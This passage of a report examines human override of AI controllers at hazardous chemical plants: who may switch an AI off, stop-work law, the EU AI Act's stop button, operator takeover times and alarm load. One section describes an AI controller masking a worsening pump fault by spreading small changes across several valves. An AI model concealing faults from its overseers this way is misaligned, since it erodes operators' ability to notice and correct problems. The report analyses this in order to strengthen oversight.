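|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one recommendation | The old setpoint stays | Control-room operator | No |
| Switch the AI off | The ordinary pressure loop takes over | Control-room operator | No, but the operator tells the supervisor |
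| Take manual control | The valve stays where the operator puts it | Control-room operator | No, but the operator tells the supervisor |
| Recommend a shutdown | None until the operator in charge decides | Anyone on site | No |
| Order a shutdown | The shutdown sequence begins | Qualified operator in charge of the unit | No |
| Refuse dangerous work | The column keeps running, but the job waits | Any worker, for their own task | No |
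| Reconnect the AI | The AI sets the pressure again | Shift supervisor | Yes, from an engineer if the cause is unknown |
| Authorise a restart | Steam returns | Shift supervisor | Yes, from a process engineer outside production if the cause is unknown |

Switching the AI off and taking manual control are easy to confuse. Suppose the AI has been holding the column at 4.95 bar. If the operator switches the AI off, the ordinary loop returns the pressure to 4.8 bar and keeps adjusting the cooling-water valve. If the operator takes manual control of the valve and leaves it 60 per cent open, nothing adjusts it. When the cooling water warms up in the afternoon, the pressure rises until somebody notices. Manual control is appropriate when the loop or transmitter is faulty. An operator who distrusts only the AI should switch off only the AI, so the screen needs a separate button for each action.

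Anyone in the table can move the column towards a safer condition without permission, but they may need permission to move it back. If the operator switches the AI off and the supervisor disagrees, the AI stays off until an engineer has looked at it. If the AI adds £4,000 of output a day, switching it off unnecessarily for a twelve-hour night costs about £2,000.

No one may use these powers to raise the AI's 5.0 bar limit or bypass the trip. Both acts weaken a protection, so they must go through change control or the bypass procedure, even when the order is urgent.

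### Shutdown and refusal in American law

The US federal process safety rule requires written procedures for emergency shutdown. According to the eCFR text, these must state the conditions that require a shutdown and assign responsibility for it to "qualified operators". The procedures must also cover start-up after an emergency shutdown, but the employer decides who may authorise it. A company that wants operators to be able to switch off an AI controller without asking permission must also write that into its procedures.

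Workers who are not in charge of a unit have much less power under federal law. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), about an appliance factory in Marion, Ohio. A wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught parts that fell from conveyors, and maintenance workers had to climb up to clear it. In June 1974 one of them fell through the screen and died. Twelve days later, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell refused an order to work on an old section of it. The company sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

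The Court unanimously upheld a regulation that protects such a refusal from punishment under narrow conditions. The worker must act in good faith, and a reasonable person would have to see a real danger of death or serious injury. There must be too little time to remove the danger through the usual official channels. Where possible, the worker must first have asked the employer to correct it. The regulation does not require the employer to pay someone who refuses, and it does not give the worker power to order a correction.

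A field operator could therefore refuse to go near the example column while the AI is driving its pressure up and down. The column would keep running under the AI's control, so the right would protect that operator but not anyone else nearby.

A federal safety inspector cannot close a plant, even after finding an imminent danger. As Perez explains, the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. The environmental regulator can issue its own order lasting up to 60 days if a lawsuit is impracticable. In Europe, the Seveso Directive on major-accident sites requires member states to prohibit operation where safety measures are seriously deficient. These powers can deal with a plant that has been unsafe for weeks, but they are too slow for a problem that develops during one shift.

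### California's refinery rule

California gives workers more authority, though only at oil refineries. Under its refinery rule, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, any employee may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Any employee may also recommend a partial or complete shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit because of a process safety hazard, and that operator may order one. Contractors' employees have the same rights.

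The employer must record every recommendation to shut down and every shutdown. It must also reply within 30 days to written hazard reports, which workers may submit anonymously. But the stop-work provisions set no deadline for answering a recommendation to shut down and do not require the operator in charge to record a reason for declining one.

The rule covers few sites. According to the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Proposed Action*, the state's general process safety standard has covered about 1,500 sites since 1992, of which only 11 were refineries. Operators at the state's chemical plants have the same shutdown powers as refinery workers only if their employers grant them. To settle lawsuits by an industry group, the notice proposes amendments that would change how employees take part in safety reviews but leave the stop-work powers as they are.

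### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 (reproduced by Perez) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to let the person overseeing the system interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". Article 26 requires the company using the system to suspend its use if there is reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed.

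These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

Annex III will cover few chemical plant controllers. Sharma and Pursiainen list the infrastructure it covers: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Within these, it covers only safety components, meaning parts whose failure could endanger people or property. A model that controls chlorine dosing at a waterworks might qualify under this heading, but one that controls a distillation column at a chemical plant would not.

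The product route has also narrowed. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the 2026 amendment exempts machinery from the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI. The European Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protections uncertain for two years. Manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, but standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

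It is uncertain how the Act applies to the example column. The Act's original product list included pressure equipment, which covers many distillation columns, so a model inside the column's trip might well need a stop function by law. Whether the AI controller needs one would depend largely on whether its failure could endanger people despite the trip and the relief valve. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* adds that a narrower definition of a safety component will apply from 2 August 2028, which may take some controllers out of the Act altogether.

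Even where Article 14 applies, it settles only part of the question. Perez points out that no public authority may use the stop button, and that the Act does not specify what conditions a company must meet before it resumes operation. A company could comply fully and still have operators who do not know whether they may press the button during a profitable run.

### Recommendations that nobody acted on

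California wrote its refinery rule after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery on 6 August 2012. The crude unit was still running while staff tried to trace a leak from one of its pipes. The pipe ruptured, and the escaping hydrocarbons caught fire.

The US Chemical Safety Board found that long before the pipe failed, five reports by Chevron's own process safety experts had recommended action against the type of corrosion that destroyed it. Managers had not carried out the recommendations, and state regulation at the time did not require them to. According to Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator, the pipe failed exactly where the experts had predicted.

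These experts had already made their recommendations, so more freedom to make them would not have helped. The refinery rule addresses this by requiring a set procedure for implementing recommendations from reviews of corrosion and other damage, which must take place at least every five years. A recommendation made during a shift needs a much faster response.

An incident on the London Underground shows what people may do if an alarm seems to go unanswered. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Perez notes that the alarm had worked as designed. Nobody had told the passengers that the driver had received it.

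On the example column, the operator in charge could have five minutes to answer a recommendation to shut down. If the operator refused, the refusal and the reason for it would go to an on-call process-safety engineer. Meanwhile, the operator would switch the AI off and lower the pressure, which has little downside and would keep the column steadier while the engineer considers the refusal.

### Why people do not use the power

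Stopping the plant always costs money, but it may not prevent an accident. Suppose a field operator smells vapour near the example column, where no instrument would detect a small leak. A shutdown would lose two days' production, worth £100,000, and a fire would cost £50 million. Counting only money, the shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of a fire is more than 1 in 500. In a borderline case, a correct decision to stop will look unnecessary afterwards 499 times out of 500. If managers judge operators by whether a fire would have happened, they will treat nearly all of these correct decisions as mistakes.

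The evidence is often ambiguous too. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms indicated high pressure in equipment inside a manufacturing building. Staff had the authority to act, but they attributed the pressure to a familiar problem with condensate, which they believed was mostly water. That explanation had been right before, but this time the cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

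Deference to the machine can keep people from looking for an explanation. Dave Strobhar, the human-factors engineer who described the operator with the broken fan belt, told Chemical Processing about another operator on the same type of unit. When the feed rate fell, this operator could say only that the advanced controller had done it. An operator who cannot explain why the controller acted has little basis for overruling it.

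Workers can begin to fear blame before they refuse anything. The day before their refusal, Deemer and Cornwell asked the plant's safety director for the phone number of the local OSHA office. The director gave it to them but told them they "had better stop and think about what [they] were doing".

A clear rule does not necessarily overcome these pressures. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high, and climb away to try again. This is called a go-around. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project, which found that only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches end in the required go-around. Most of the others presumably end in a safe landing, so pilots learn that continuing usually works.

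Airlines can calculate such a rate because they record flights in enough detail to identify every unstable approach. A plant usually records the shutdowns that operators ordered but not the occasions when they should have ordered one. Two shutdowns in a year could mean that operators stopped the plant both times it was necessary, or that they stopped it only two of the sixty times it was necessary.

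### How often anyone stops a harmful AI

Perez, a law professor, has tried to measure how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. The study used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents based on the reports, using definitions Perez had set beforehand. Perez settled the disagreements personally or by rules registered in advance.

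After Perez removed incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from an automatic cut-off inside the system. The others came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers.

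Perez then asked what had prevented a stop in the 972 cases. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing:

| Type of harm | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| All types | 506 | 126 |

The 51 physical cases are weak evidence that hazardous plants mainly need better technology for stopping AI. Eighteen involved chatbots, mostly in connection with self-harm or medical advice, 15 involved vehicles and nine involved robots. A chemical plant differs from all of these because it already has trips, relief valves and shutdown sequences. The 340 cases in which people had a stop and did not use it are closer to the situation in a control room.

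By Perez's counts, people used an available stop in about 40 per cent of cases. The true share is probably higher, for two reasons. A stop that prevents harm seldom gets into a database of harms. The two models' classifications also often differed on whether a stop had been available or merely possible, and Perez classified such a stop as available but unused if no other rule settled the matter.

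The coding is another source of error. The models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 per cent. Agreement did not guarantee accuracy, since Perez re-examined 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or serious, and changed the coding of five. There is no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps, which also depends on a rule that counted harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap.

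The finding that most harmful systems kept running is more reliable. The system was not stopped in 83 per cent of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically. But the finding covers only reported incidents, which are mostly cases of misinformation, fraud and the like.

### Needless overrides

Operators can also intervene too readily. This could become common under the rule Dow's Brian Ashcraft described, that operators should switch off whatever they cannot explain. According to Ashcraft, operators and engineers abandon AI advisers because these systems often cannot explain how they reached their conclusions.

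Ashcraft's rule is sensible during a night shift, because the operator cannot tell a clever move from the first effect of a faulty transmitter, and a few hours of ordinary control does little harm. But operators who followed the rule strictly at Yokkaichi would have ended the 35-day run, and part of an AI controller's value comes from moves that people would not have made.

The cost of Ashcraft's rule depends mostly on how quickly the AI is reconnected. Suppose the AI on the example column makes one inexplicable move a week, and one in 50 of these moves comes from a real fault. If the operator switches it off each time and an engineer clears it within two hours, the company loses about £17,000 of output a year and catches about one fault. If the AI stays off for three days each time because nobody wants to be responsible for reconnecting it, the company loses £624,000 a year without catching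 any more faults.

If an AI stays off for months, the plant may have changed since it last ran, so reconnecting it is more like installing a new model than turning the old one back on. Time limits would help. For example, the plant could require the control engineer to return the AI to service or formally withdraw it after a week. After a month off, the AI could be required to calculate moves for several days without applying them before it controls the column again.

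A needless shutdown is more serious than a needless disconnection, because it costs £100,000 on the example column and requires a restart, which has its own dangers. Even so, the shutdown button should be easy to find and use. Washington's transit authority chose not to publicise the stop buttons on its escalators, for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. A plant has even less reason to hide its button, because trained operators are less likely than the public to press it for fun.

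### Protections that might help

Legal protection alone is too slow to reassure an operator. Deemer and Cornwell refused to work in July 1974, and the Supreme Court did not rule on the dispute over six hours' pay until February 1980. The employer can reassure operators sooner by stating in writing that nobody will lose pay, a bonus or a promotion over an override made in good faith. Operators are more likely to believe this if the production plan already allows for days without the AI.

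Publicity may make people more willing to use a stop button. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This is only one comparison, and news of the first death may have had more effect than the campaign. The equivalent in a plant would be to have every operator switch off the AI during an ordinary shift, so that nobody does it for the first time in an emergency.

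Switching off the AI need not always depend on someone's willingness to do it. The company can list conditions under which the AI must be off, such as a difference of more than 0.1 bar between two pressure transmitters, or a bypass of the trip. The go-around figure is a reason not to rely on people to follow such a list. Aviation has responded with automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. A plant can go further and let software outside the AI disconnect it when a listed condition occurs, because the plant can fall back on ordinary control. Operators would then need to judge only the cases that nobody could define in advance.

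For those cases, the most common proposal is a no-blame review of every override. An engineer from outside the shift's chain of command asks what the operator saw, compares it with the AI's log and reports back to the operator within a week. The reviewer judges whether the decision was reasonable given what the operator knew at the time, and managers may not use that judgment in an appraisal unless the override was deliberate misuse. Managers can also treat the number of overrides as a warning sign, but if they set a target for reducing it, operators would again be blamed for overriding.

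If the reviewer examines only overrides, an operator can avoid the interview by leaving the AI on. The reviewer should therefore also examine a sample of cases where the AI made a strange move and the operator allowed it, and ask the same questions about them.

The case for no-blame review rests more on reasoning than on measurement, and California's experience does not settle it. The state's standards board reports significant improvements in refinery safety since the 2017 rule, along with a continuing high rate of disruptions. But the rule introduced the stop-work procedures together with corrosion reviews, safety-culture assessments and many other measures, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

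A company could test the review on its own operators. In a training simulator, an instructor makes the AI behave strangely and records whether the operator switches it off. If 30 per cent switch it off before the company introduces the reviews and 60 per cent do a year later, about 40 drills in each period would usually be enough to distinguish the change from chance. The instructor should also include drills where the AI behaves correctly but unusually. Otherwise the company could not tell whether its operators had become better at recognising faults or were simply switching the AI off more often.

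## Whether operators can take over in time

An operator who is willing to override the AI still has to do it before the trip acts. The risk calculation for the example column assumes that the operator's response to the 5.2 bar alarm works nine times out of ten. Whether that assumption holds depends on how quickly the pressure rises and how long the operator needs to stop it.

### From the alarm to the trip

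Suppose the cooling weakens and the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a minute. The operator then has 8 minutes between the alarm at 5.2 bar and the trip at 6.0 bar. The table lists the steps of the response with illustrative times and compares this upset with one twice as fast.

| Step | What happens | Minutes since the alarm | Pressure if it rises 0.1 bar a minute | Pressure if it rises 0.2 bar a minute |
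|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator hears the alarm and finds it on the screen | 0.5 | 5.25 | 5.3 |
| Diagnose | The operator compares pressure, water flow and valve positions | 2.5 | 5.45 | 5.7 |
| Decide | The operator chooses to cut the steam | 3 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Act | The operator switches the AI off and closes the steam valve | 3.5 | 5.55 | 5.9 |
| Wait | The column stops making excess vapour | 5 | 5.7 | Tripped at 4 minutes |

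In the slower upset, the operator's response takes 5 of the 8 minutes and the pressure peaks at 5.7 bar, so the company may count the response as a protection layer. In the faster upset, the operator closes the right valve after 3.5 minutes, but the column still trips half a minute later. The company may not count this response as a protection layer, even though the operator made no mistake.

Five minutes is only a typical response time, and the credit depends on how often operators respond too slowly. If two operators in ten need more than 8 minutes, the response fails twice as often as the calculation assumes. About 30 drills without a late response would support a failure probability of 10 per cent or less, at 95 per cent confidence. But drills will make operators look faster than they are if they know a drill is coming. People take time to switch from monitoring a process to controlling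 it (Human Factors 101, *The Ironies of Automation*, 2020), and an operator waiting for a drill has already begun to switch.

The earlier calculation also assumed that the operator's response had the same 0.1 chance of failing in every upset. With the AI running close to its limit, the column has one demand a year. If one demand in five is too fast for the operator, the average chance of failure is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.28. The frequency of a major release then rises from 1 in 100,000 per year to 2.8 in 100,000, nearly three times the target.

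### When the AI hides a fault

By compensating for a gradual fault, an AI controller can hide it until no further compensation is possible, and the upset then develops quickly. Suppose the AI directly controls a cooling-water valve that is normally 60 per cent open. As the cooling-water pump wears out over several weeks, the AI opens the valve further until it is fully open. The pressure stays at 4.8 bar during this time, so no alarm sounds.

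Then a change of feed produces extra vapour, enough to raise the pressure by 0.2 bar a minute if nothing offsets it. With a healthy pump, opening the valve from 60 to 100 per cent would have offset half of the rise. The pressure would have risen by 0.1 bar a minute, giving the operator 8 minutes to respond. Because the valve is already fully open, the operator has 4 minutes and needs 5. The pressure also reaches the alarm in 2 minutes instead of 4, so someone is less likely to notice the trend before the alarm sounds.

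An ordinary feedback loop also hides faults, because it keeps opening the valve to hold the pressure. But an operator who knows the loop can see one valve creeping open. An AI that controls several valves could increase the cooling water a little, trim the steam and reduce the feed, and no single change would look unusual.

The plant can set an alarm on the controller's output as well as on the pressure. On the example column, the software could alert the operator when the cooling-water valve has averaged more than 85 per cent open over an hour, which would leave time to repair the pump.

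Lowering the pressure alarm would also give the operator more time, but the higher pressure at which the AI runs the column would cause false alarms. The alarm would have to sound at 5.0 bar to provide 5 minutes in the faster upset. If the AI holds the column at an average of 4.95 bar, with the fluctuations described earlier, about one reading in six exceeds 5.0. An alarm at 5.1 bar would sound falsely about twice a day if the software took one independent reading a minute, and would still provide only four and a half minutes. Lowering the average to 4.8 bar would reduce false alarms at 5.0 to about one every three weeks, but it would also reduce output.

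### What a good handover contains

If the AI only writes setpoints, the ordinary control loop is already running and takes over easily. Handover is harder when the AI moves a valve directly, because the ordinary loop then needs a starting value for its output.

Suppose the AI has the cooling-water valve 85 per cent open when control transfers to the loop, and the pressure is 4.9 bar against the loop's setpoint of 4.8. The current error adds 2 points to the loop's output. If the integral term, which builds up over time, is still at 58 from the last time the loop ran, the loop will move the valve to 60 per cent and reduce cooling when the column needs it. Engineers prevent this by having the software set the integral term to 83 at the moment of transfer, so that the output starts at 85. Likewise, under manual control, the operator's valve setting should start at the AI's last output.

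Starting the control loop from the AI's last output, known as matching, is the wrong choice if that output was the problem. If a faulty AI has closed the cooling-water valve to 20 per cent open, a matched loop starts there and at first opens the valve by only about 2 percentage points every five minutes for an error of 0.1 bar. The operator therefore needs a second option that sends the valve to a preset position, perhaps 70 per cent open. The software could select this option automatically if the AI's last move had failed one of its checks.

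The person taking over also needs to know what the AI was compensating for. A useful handover display for the column would show how far each valve has moved in the past day and how much travel it has left, which sensor readings the software has rejected, and how the pressure will change over the next ten minutes if nobody acts. In the worn-pump example, the most important item on the display is that the cooling-water valve is fully open. An operator who sees this can reduce the steam immediately instead of spending a minute trying to add water. CISA suggests building AI monitoring into the screens operators already use, which saves them from searching for this information during an upset.

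The fallback controller must still work when the operator needs it. If the AI has run the column for a year, the fallback controller may still have settings that suited a clean condenser and a new pump. It may now make the pressure swing without anyone having noticed. Running the column on the fallback controller for one quiet hour a month would reveal this and cost about £170 in lost output each time. CISA also wants plants to add the AI's failure states, and the ways to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety and incident procedures.

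### The loss of practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation can make a takeover harder. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, many of them difficult, and designers may have given little thought to supporting them.

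To take over, an operator needs the manual skill to steady the process and the diagnostic skill to find the fault. Bainbridge cites older studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and quickly, with as few adjustments as possible, while inexperienced operators made it oscillate around the target. On the example column, the pressure peaks at 5.7 bar when a practised operator responds to the slower upset. If an unpractised operator's corrections make the pressure swing by another 0.3 bar, the column trips.

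According to Bainbridge, physical skills fade without use, and an AI controller removes most of the occasions for using them. At Yokkaichi, the AI took over a job that operators had done about 48 times in a twelve-hour shift, so a new operator had little routine reason to learn it. The example column has one demand a year, so each of its five crews faces a real emergency about once every five years.

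Automation can still make a plant safer overall, even if operators become less reliable at taking over. Suppose an AI controller reduced the demands on the safeguards from one a year to one every ten years, but made operators twice as likely to fail when responding. The risk would still fall by a factor of five. Bainbridge's argument is most worrying for a controller like the one on the example column, which both makes demands more frequent and gives operators less practice.

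CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss critical safety information if the AI misses it, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment manually. It gives no estimate of how quickly this happens or how much slower a takeover becomes, so the company needs its own measurements. It can time every crew in the simulator before the AI enters service, then again after six months and after a year. If the typical response to the slower upset lengthens from five minutes to seven, many individual responses will take more than eight. Without the first drills, the company won't know whether the AI caused the delay or the crews were always that slow.

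### How many alarms a person can handle

The timed sequence assumes that the operator is free when the alarm sounds. If each alarm takes five minutes to deal with, one alarm every ten minutes takes up half of the operator's time, and one every five minutes takes up all of it. The best-known benchmark is consistent with this. EEMUA 191, an alarm guide from a British association of equipment users, treats an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in steady running, and up to about ten alarms in the first ten minutes of a major upset as manageable.

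An upset can easily exceed the second figure because one fault sets off many alarms. The simulated acetone plant described earlier has 22 alarms. If a power dip triggered all of them within four minutes, the operator would have about 11 seconds for each.

AI can add to this load. CISA warns that false alarms from an AI system can distract operators and lead to further mistakes, and advises plants to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose the example column has one serious upset a year, and an early-warning model catches every one but also gives one false warning a week. Only about one warning in 53 would be real. An operator who ignores every warning would be right 98 per cent of the time but would miss the warning of the serious upset.

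### The alarms at La Porte

The fatal 2014 release at DuPont's La Porte plant involved no AI, but it shows that operators can respond promptly and still fail because they misdiagnose the problem. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes the incident in *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019).

Staff were trying to restart an insecticide unit. Water had entered a methyl mercaptan supply pipe, and in the cold the two had formed an ice-like plug. Workers ran hot water over the pipe to melt the plug. Because the chemical would expand as it warmed, they also opened valves that connected the pipe to a waste-gas line. The work released small amounts of methyl mercaptan, and gas alarms appeared on the control panel 32 times in the 17 hours before the disaster. Some staff took these alarms to be a side effect of the repair. They were also used to the smell, which people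 can detect at a tiny fraction of a dangerous concentration.

Early on 15 November the plug melted, and liquid methyl mercaptan flowed into the waste-gas line. Pressure alarms began at 2:51 am. The control-room operator noticed them and called for help, but everyone blamed the condensate that often collected in that line. Workers usually drained it by hand, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Safety Board Uncovers Flaws at the DuPont Insecticide Plant* quotes an investigator as saying that this "just became a normal response". Between 3:01 and 3:13, somebody, probably the shift supervisor, opened the drain valves and released the toxic liquid into the building.

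Three gas detectors inside the building set off alarms between 3:24 and 3:26. The control-room operator acknowledged them while still concentrating on the high pressure, and later could not remember them. At about 3:30 a worker radioed for help, and three colleagues ran into the building without breathing protection. The release continued for about 40 minutes before control-room staff understood how serious it was.

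The gas alarms came once every 32 minutes on average, so they would not have looked excessive against the ten-minute benchmark, although the control room had other alarms as well. Cutting the number of alarms would not have been enough, because the staff had learned from experience that these alarms did not require them to leave. They had little reason to think otherwise, since the building had no lights or sirens connected to the detectors, and the detectors alarmed only at 25 parts per million, although the federal exposure limit was 10.

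The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed the disaster on flawed engineering design and a lack of adequate safeguards, not on the operators. But a company that relies on an operator's response has to consider that the operator may act quickly on the wrong explanation. On the example column, an operator who thinks the transmitter is faulty might spend the whole 8 minutes checking it.

At La Porte, software that displayed the steadily falling level in the methyl mercaptan tank beside the rising pressure might have helped operators work out where the liquid was coming from. Nobody examined those data until hours into the emergency. The control-room operator could have done so, but had been asked to draw maps of the building for the rescue team.

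### Running a plant by hand for days

If a cyberattack disables the whole control system, operators may have to run the plant by hand for days. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without the central control system. It presented the results in November in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026). Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that 15 per cent said they were fully capable, 34 per cent said they were partially capable and 40 per cent did not know.

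Security leaders were far more confident. In a separate survey, SANS asked them what would happen if an attacker fully compromised their company's ordinary business computers. Every leader who answered expected production to continue, and 62 per cent expected it to run temporarily on manual controls. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two surveys asked different questions and SANS did not report how many leaders replied (Hinton, 2026, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*). Seven security vendors also sponsored the survey.

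The respondents behind the 15 per cent figure were mainly security professionals, so some of those who did not know may work at plants whose operators do. The question also covers loss of the whole control system, which is much harder to handle than loss of an AI controller. Operators would have to control every valve themselves, and a site where that is impossible should shut down. If only the AI on the example column fails, the ordinary loop still holds the pressure.

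Staffing limits how much of a plant can be run by hand. If each valve needs a minute of attention every ten minutes, one operator can look after ten valves at most, with no time for alarms, breaks or mistakes. A unit with 40 control loops, with one valve each, would need at least four operators, but its normal crew might be two. Running the unit by hand for 48 hours would take four twelve-hour shifts of at least four operators each.

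Few companies have tested whether they could keep a plant running manually for two days. Hinton reports that 29 per cent of respondents test their resilience plans at least once a year, while 16 per cent have never formally tested them. Plant managers and frontline operators must attend only 58 per cent of the leaders' incident exercises, while IT security staff must attend 83 per cent. In an earlier survey, the SANS Institute found that 56 per cent of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running their engineering systems in a reduced or manual capacity. Having such a plan, or testing it in a short exercise, does not show whether the plant could keep going for two days.

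Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports two findings that closely fit Bainbridge's argument. In 68 per cent of organisations, losing one or two key people would delay or endanger the response to an incident, and a third are using AI or automation to make up for possible staff shortages. Doing so could relieve the experts of routine work, but it could also leave fewer people who know how to manage without the software.

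### Which remedies are worth their cost

Manual practice is the most direct remedy for lost skill. On the example column, each of the five crews could run one shift a month with the AI off. Those 60 shifts a year would cost £120,000 in lost output and use all of the 30-day allowance in the earlier production plan. One shift per crew every three months would cost £40,000 and leave 20 days for real faults. The operators would learn how the column behaves on the ordinary loop, but would not practise moving valves by hand. Controlling a hazardous column by hand just for practice adds risk, so most of that practice belongs in the simulator.

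Simulator drills can include the rare and fast events that operators don't see on a quiet shift. They should also include misleading events, such as a high pressure with a familiar, harmless explanation that is wrong. SANS recommends testing resilience plans every year with the operators who would run the plant manually. Among companies that test yearly and include their control systems in continuity planning, 46 per cent believe they could restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27 per cent of all respondents. These figures are estimates rather than measured recoveries, and better-run companies may be more likely both to test yearly and to recover quickly.

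Alarm reduction costs less than operator practice because much of it only has to be done once. Engineers can group the alarms that follow from one fault and remove those that require no action. Each removal should go through change control, since an alarm that is useless in normal operation may be vital during start-up.

Explanations from the AI are a less certain remedy. CISA considers it an open question whether current techniques for explaining AI models are adequate for industrial control. Operators also need time to read an explanation, and the operator in the timed sequence has two minutes for the whole diagnosis. An explanation that the AI expects warmer cooling water is useful only if the operator can check it quickly against a thermometer. CISA's advice to train staff to check AI output by other means, including vibration sensors and their own senses, seems more dependable.

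All the other remedies assume that the operator has time to respond, and staffing rules protect that time. Suppose an AI controller allows the company to assign three columns to one operator. If one column fully occupies the operator for a fifth of the time, the response to an alarm on another can fail one time in five even if nobody makes a mistake, which is too often to credit it with a tenfold reduction in risk. The company should also plan for the night shift. At La Porte, the emergency team relied on the shift supervisor for technical knowledge, but the supervisor was among the dead, and the designated backups did not work at night or on weekends.

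### Whether a human override should count as a safeguard

For fast hazards, there is a strong argument for giving an override no safety credit. The operator on the example column cannot finish in 4 minutes, and training is unlikely to save enough time for a comfortable margin. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) notes that an incorrect or late response can itself trigger an incident, and that a risk study may list an operator's action as a cause of an accident as well as a protection against one.

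One argument for keeping the override is that people catch hazards designers did not foresee. The operator who heard about the broken fan belt knew something that no instrument had measured. Trips and risk calculations cover only the hazards someone has listed. If the company removed the override because it earned no credit in the risk calculation, it would lose protection against hazards the calculation left out.

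Both arguments can be right, because a company can let operators switch off the AI at any time and still design the trip on the assumption that nobody will do so quickly enough. It should take credit for the operators' response only in slow upsets where timed drills have shown that the response works.

The example column can afford this. If the AI holds it at 4.8 bar, demands return to one every ten years. With no credit for the operator, the frequency of a major release is then:

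0.1 per year × 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000 per year

This exactly meets the target. At 5.0 bar, the frequency without that credit is ten times the target, as calculated earlier, so the company would need another independent automatic safeguard before it could take the extra output. Separate equipment could automate the operator's usual response by cutting the steam at 5.2 bar. That would take seconds instead of minutes, but it would remove the takeover operators understand best and leave them with the unfamiliar ones.

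## How failures spread from one layer to another

An automatic steam cut at 5.2 bar would protect the example column only if it could fail separately from the trip. If both measure the pressure through the same small pipe, one blockage disables both. Executives, change reviewers, operators and automatic equipment are each supposed to catch what the others miss, which also works only if they can fail separately.

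### Why layers are not independent chances

Suppose the operator's response to an alarm fails 1 time in 10 and the trip fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 1,000:

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

Now suppose a technician may have calibrated both pressure transmitters with the same faulty gauge, and the probability that this has disabled both the alarm and the trip is 0.005. The combined probability becomes:

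0.005 + 0.995 × 0.001 = about 0.006

This is six times worse, even though the shared cause is rarer than either layer's own failures. The shared cause also limits what better equipment can achieve. A trip ten times as reliable would reduce the total only to 0.0051, while using two gauges would bring it back to 0.001.

When the AI runs the column at 5.0 bar, there is one demand a year. If the relief valve fails 1 time in 100, the shared fault raises the frequency of a major release to 6 in 100,000 per year, six times the target. Before the AI, there was one demand every ten years, and the frequency would have stayed within the target even with the same fault.

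Layers can also fail together because they are weak at the same times. Suppose that for a tenth of the year, during start-ups and staff shortages, operators miss half of their alarms and the trip fails 11 times in 200. For the rest of the year, operators miss 1 alarm in 18 and the trip fails 1 time in 200. Over the whole year, operators miss 1 alarm in 10 and the trip fails 1 time in 100, but both fail together 3 times in 1,000. An engineer who multiplies the yearly averages gets 1 in 1,000, which underestimates the risk by a factor of three.

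Nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a board's failure, so this arithmetic applies only to the alarm response and the equipment. But the board pays for every other layer, so its decisions affect them all.

### Shared causes under AI control

The transmitter in the earlier example, which read 0.3 bar low, gave the AI, the filter and the alarm the same wrong pressure. The trip's separate transmitter helps only if it has its own connection to the column and its own power supply. Different technicians can also calibrate the two transmitters in different months, which costs little.

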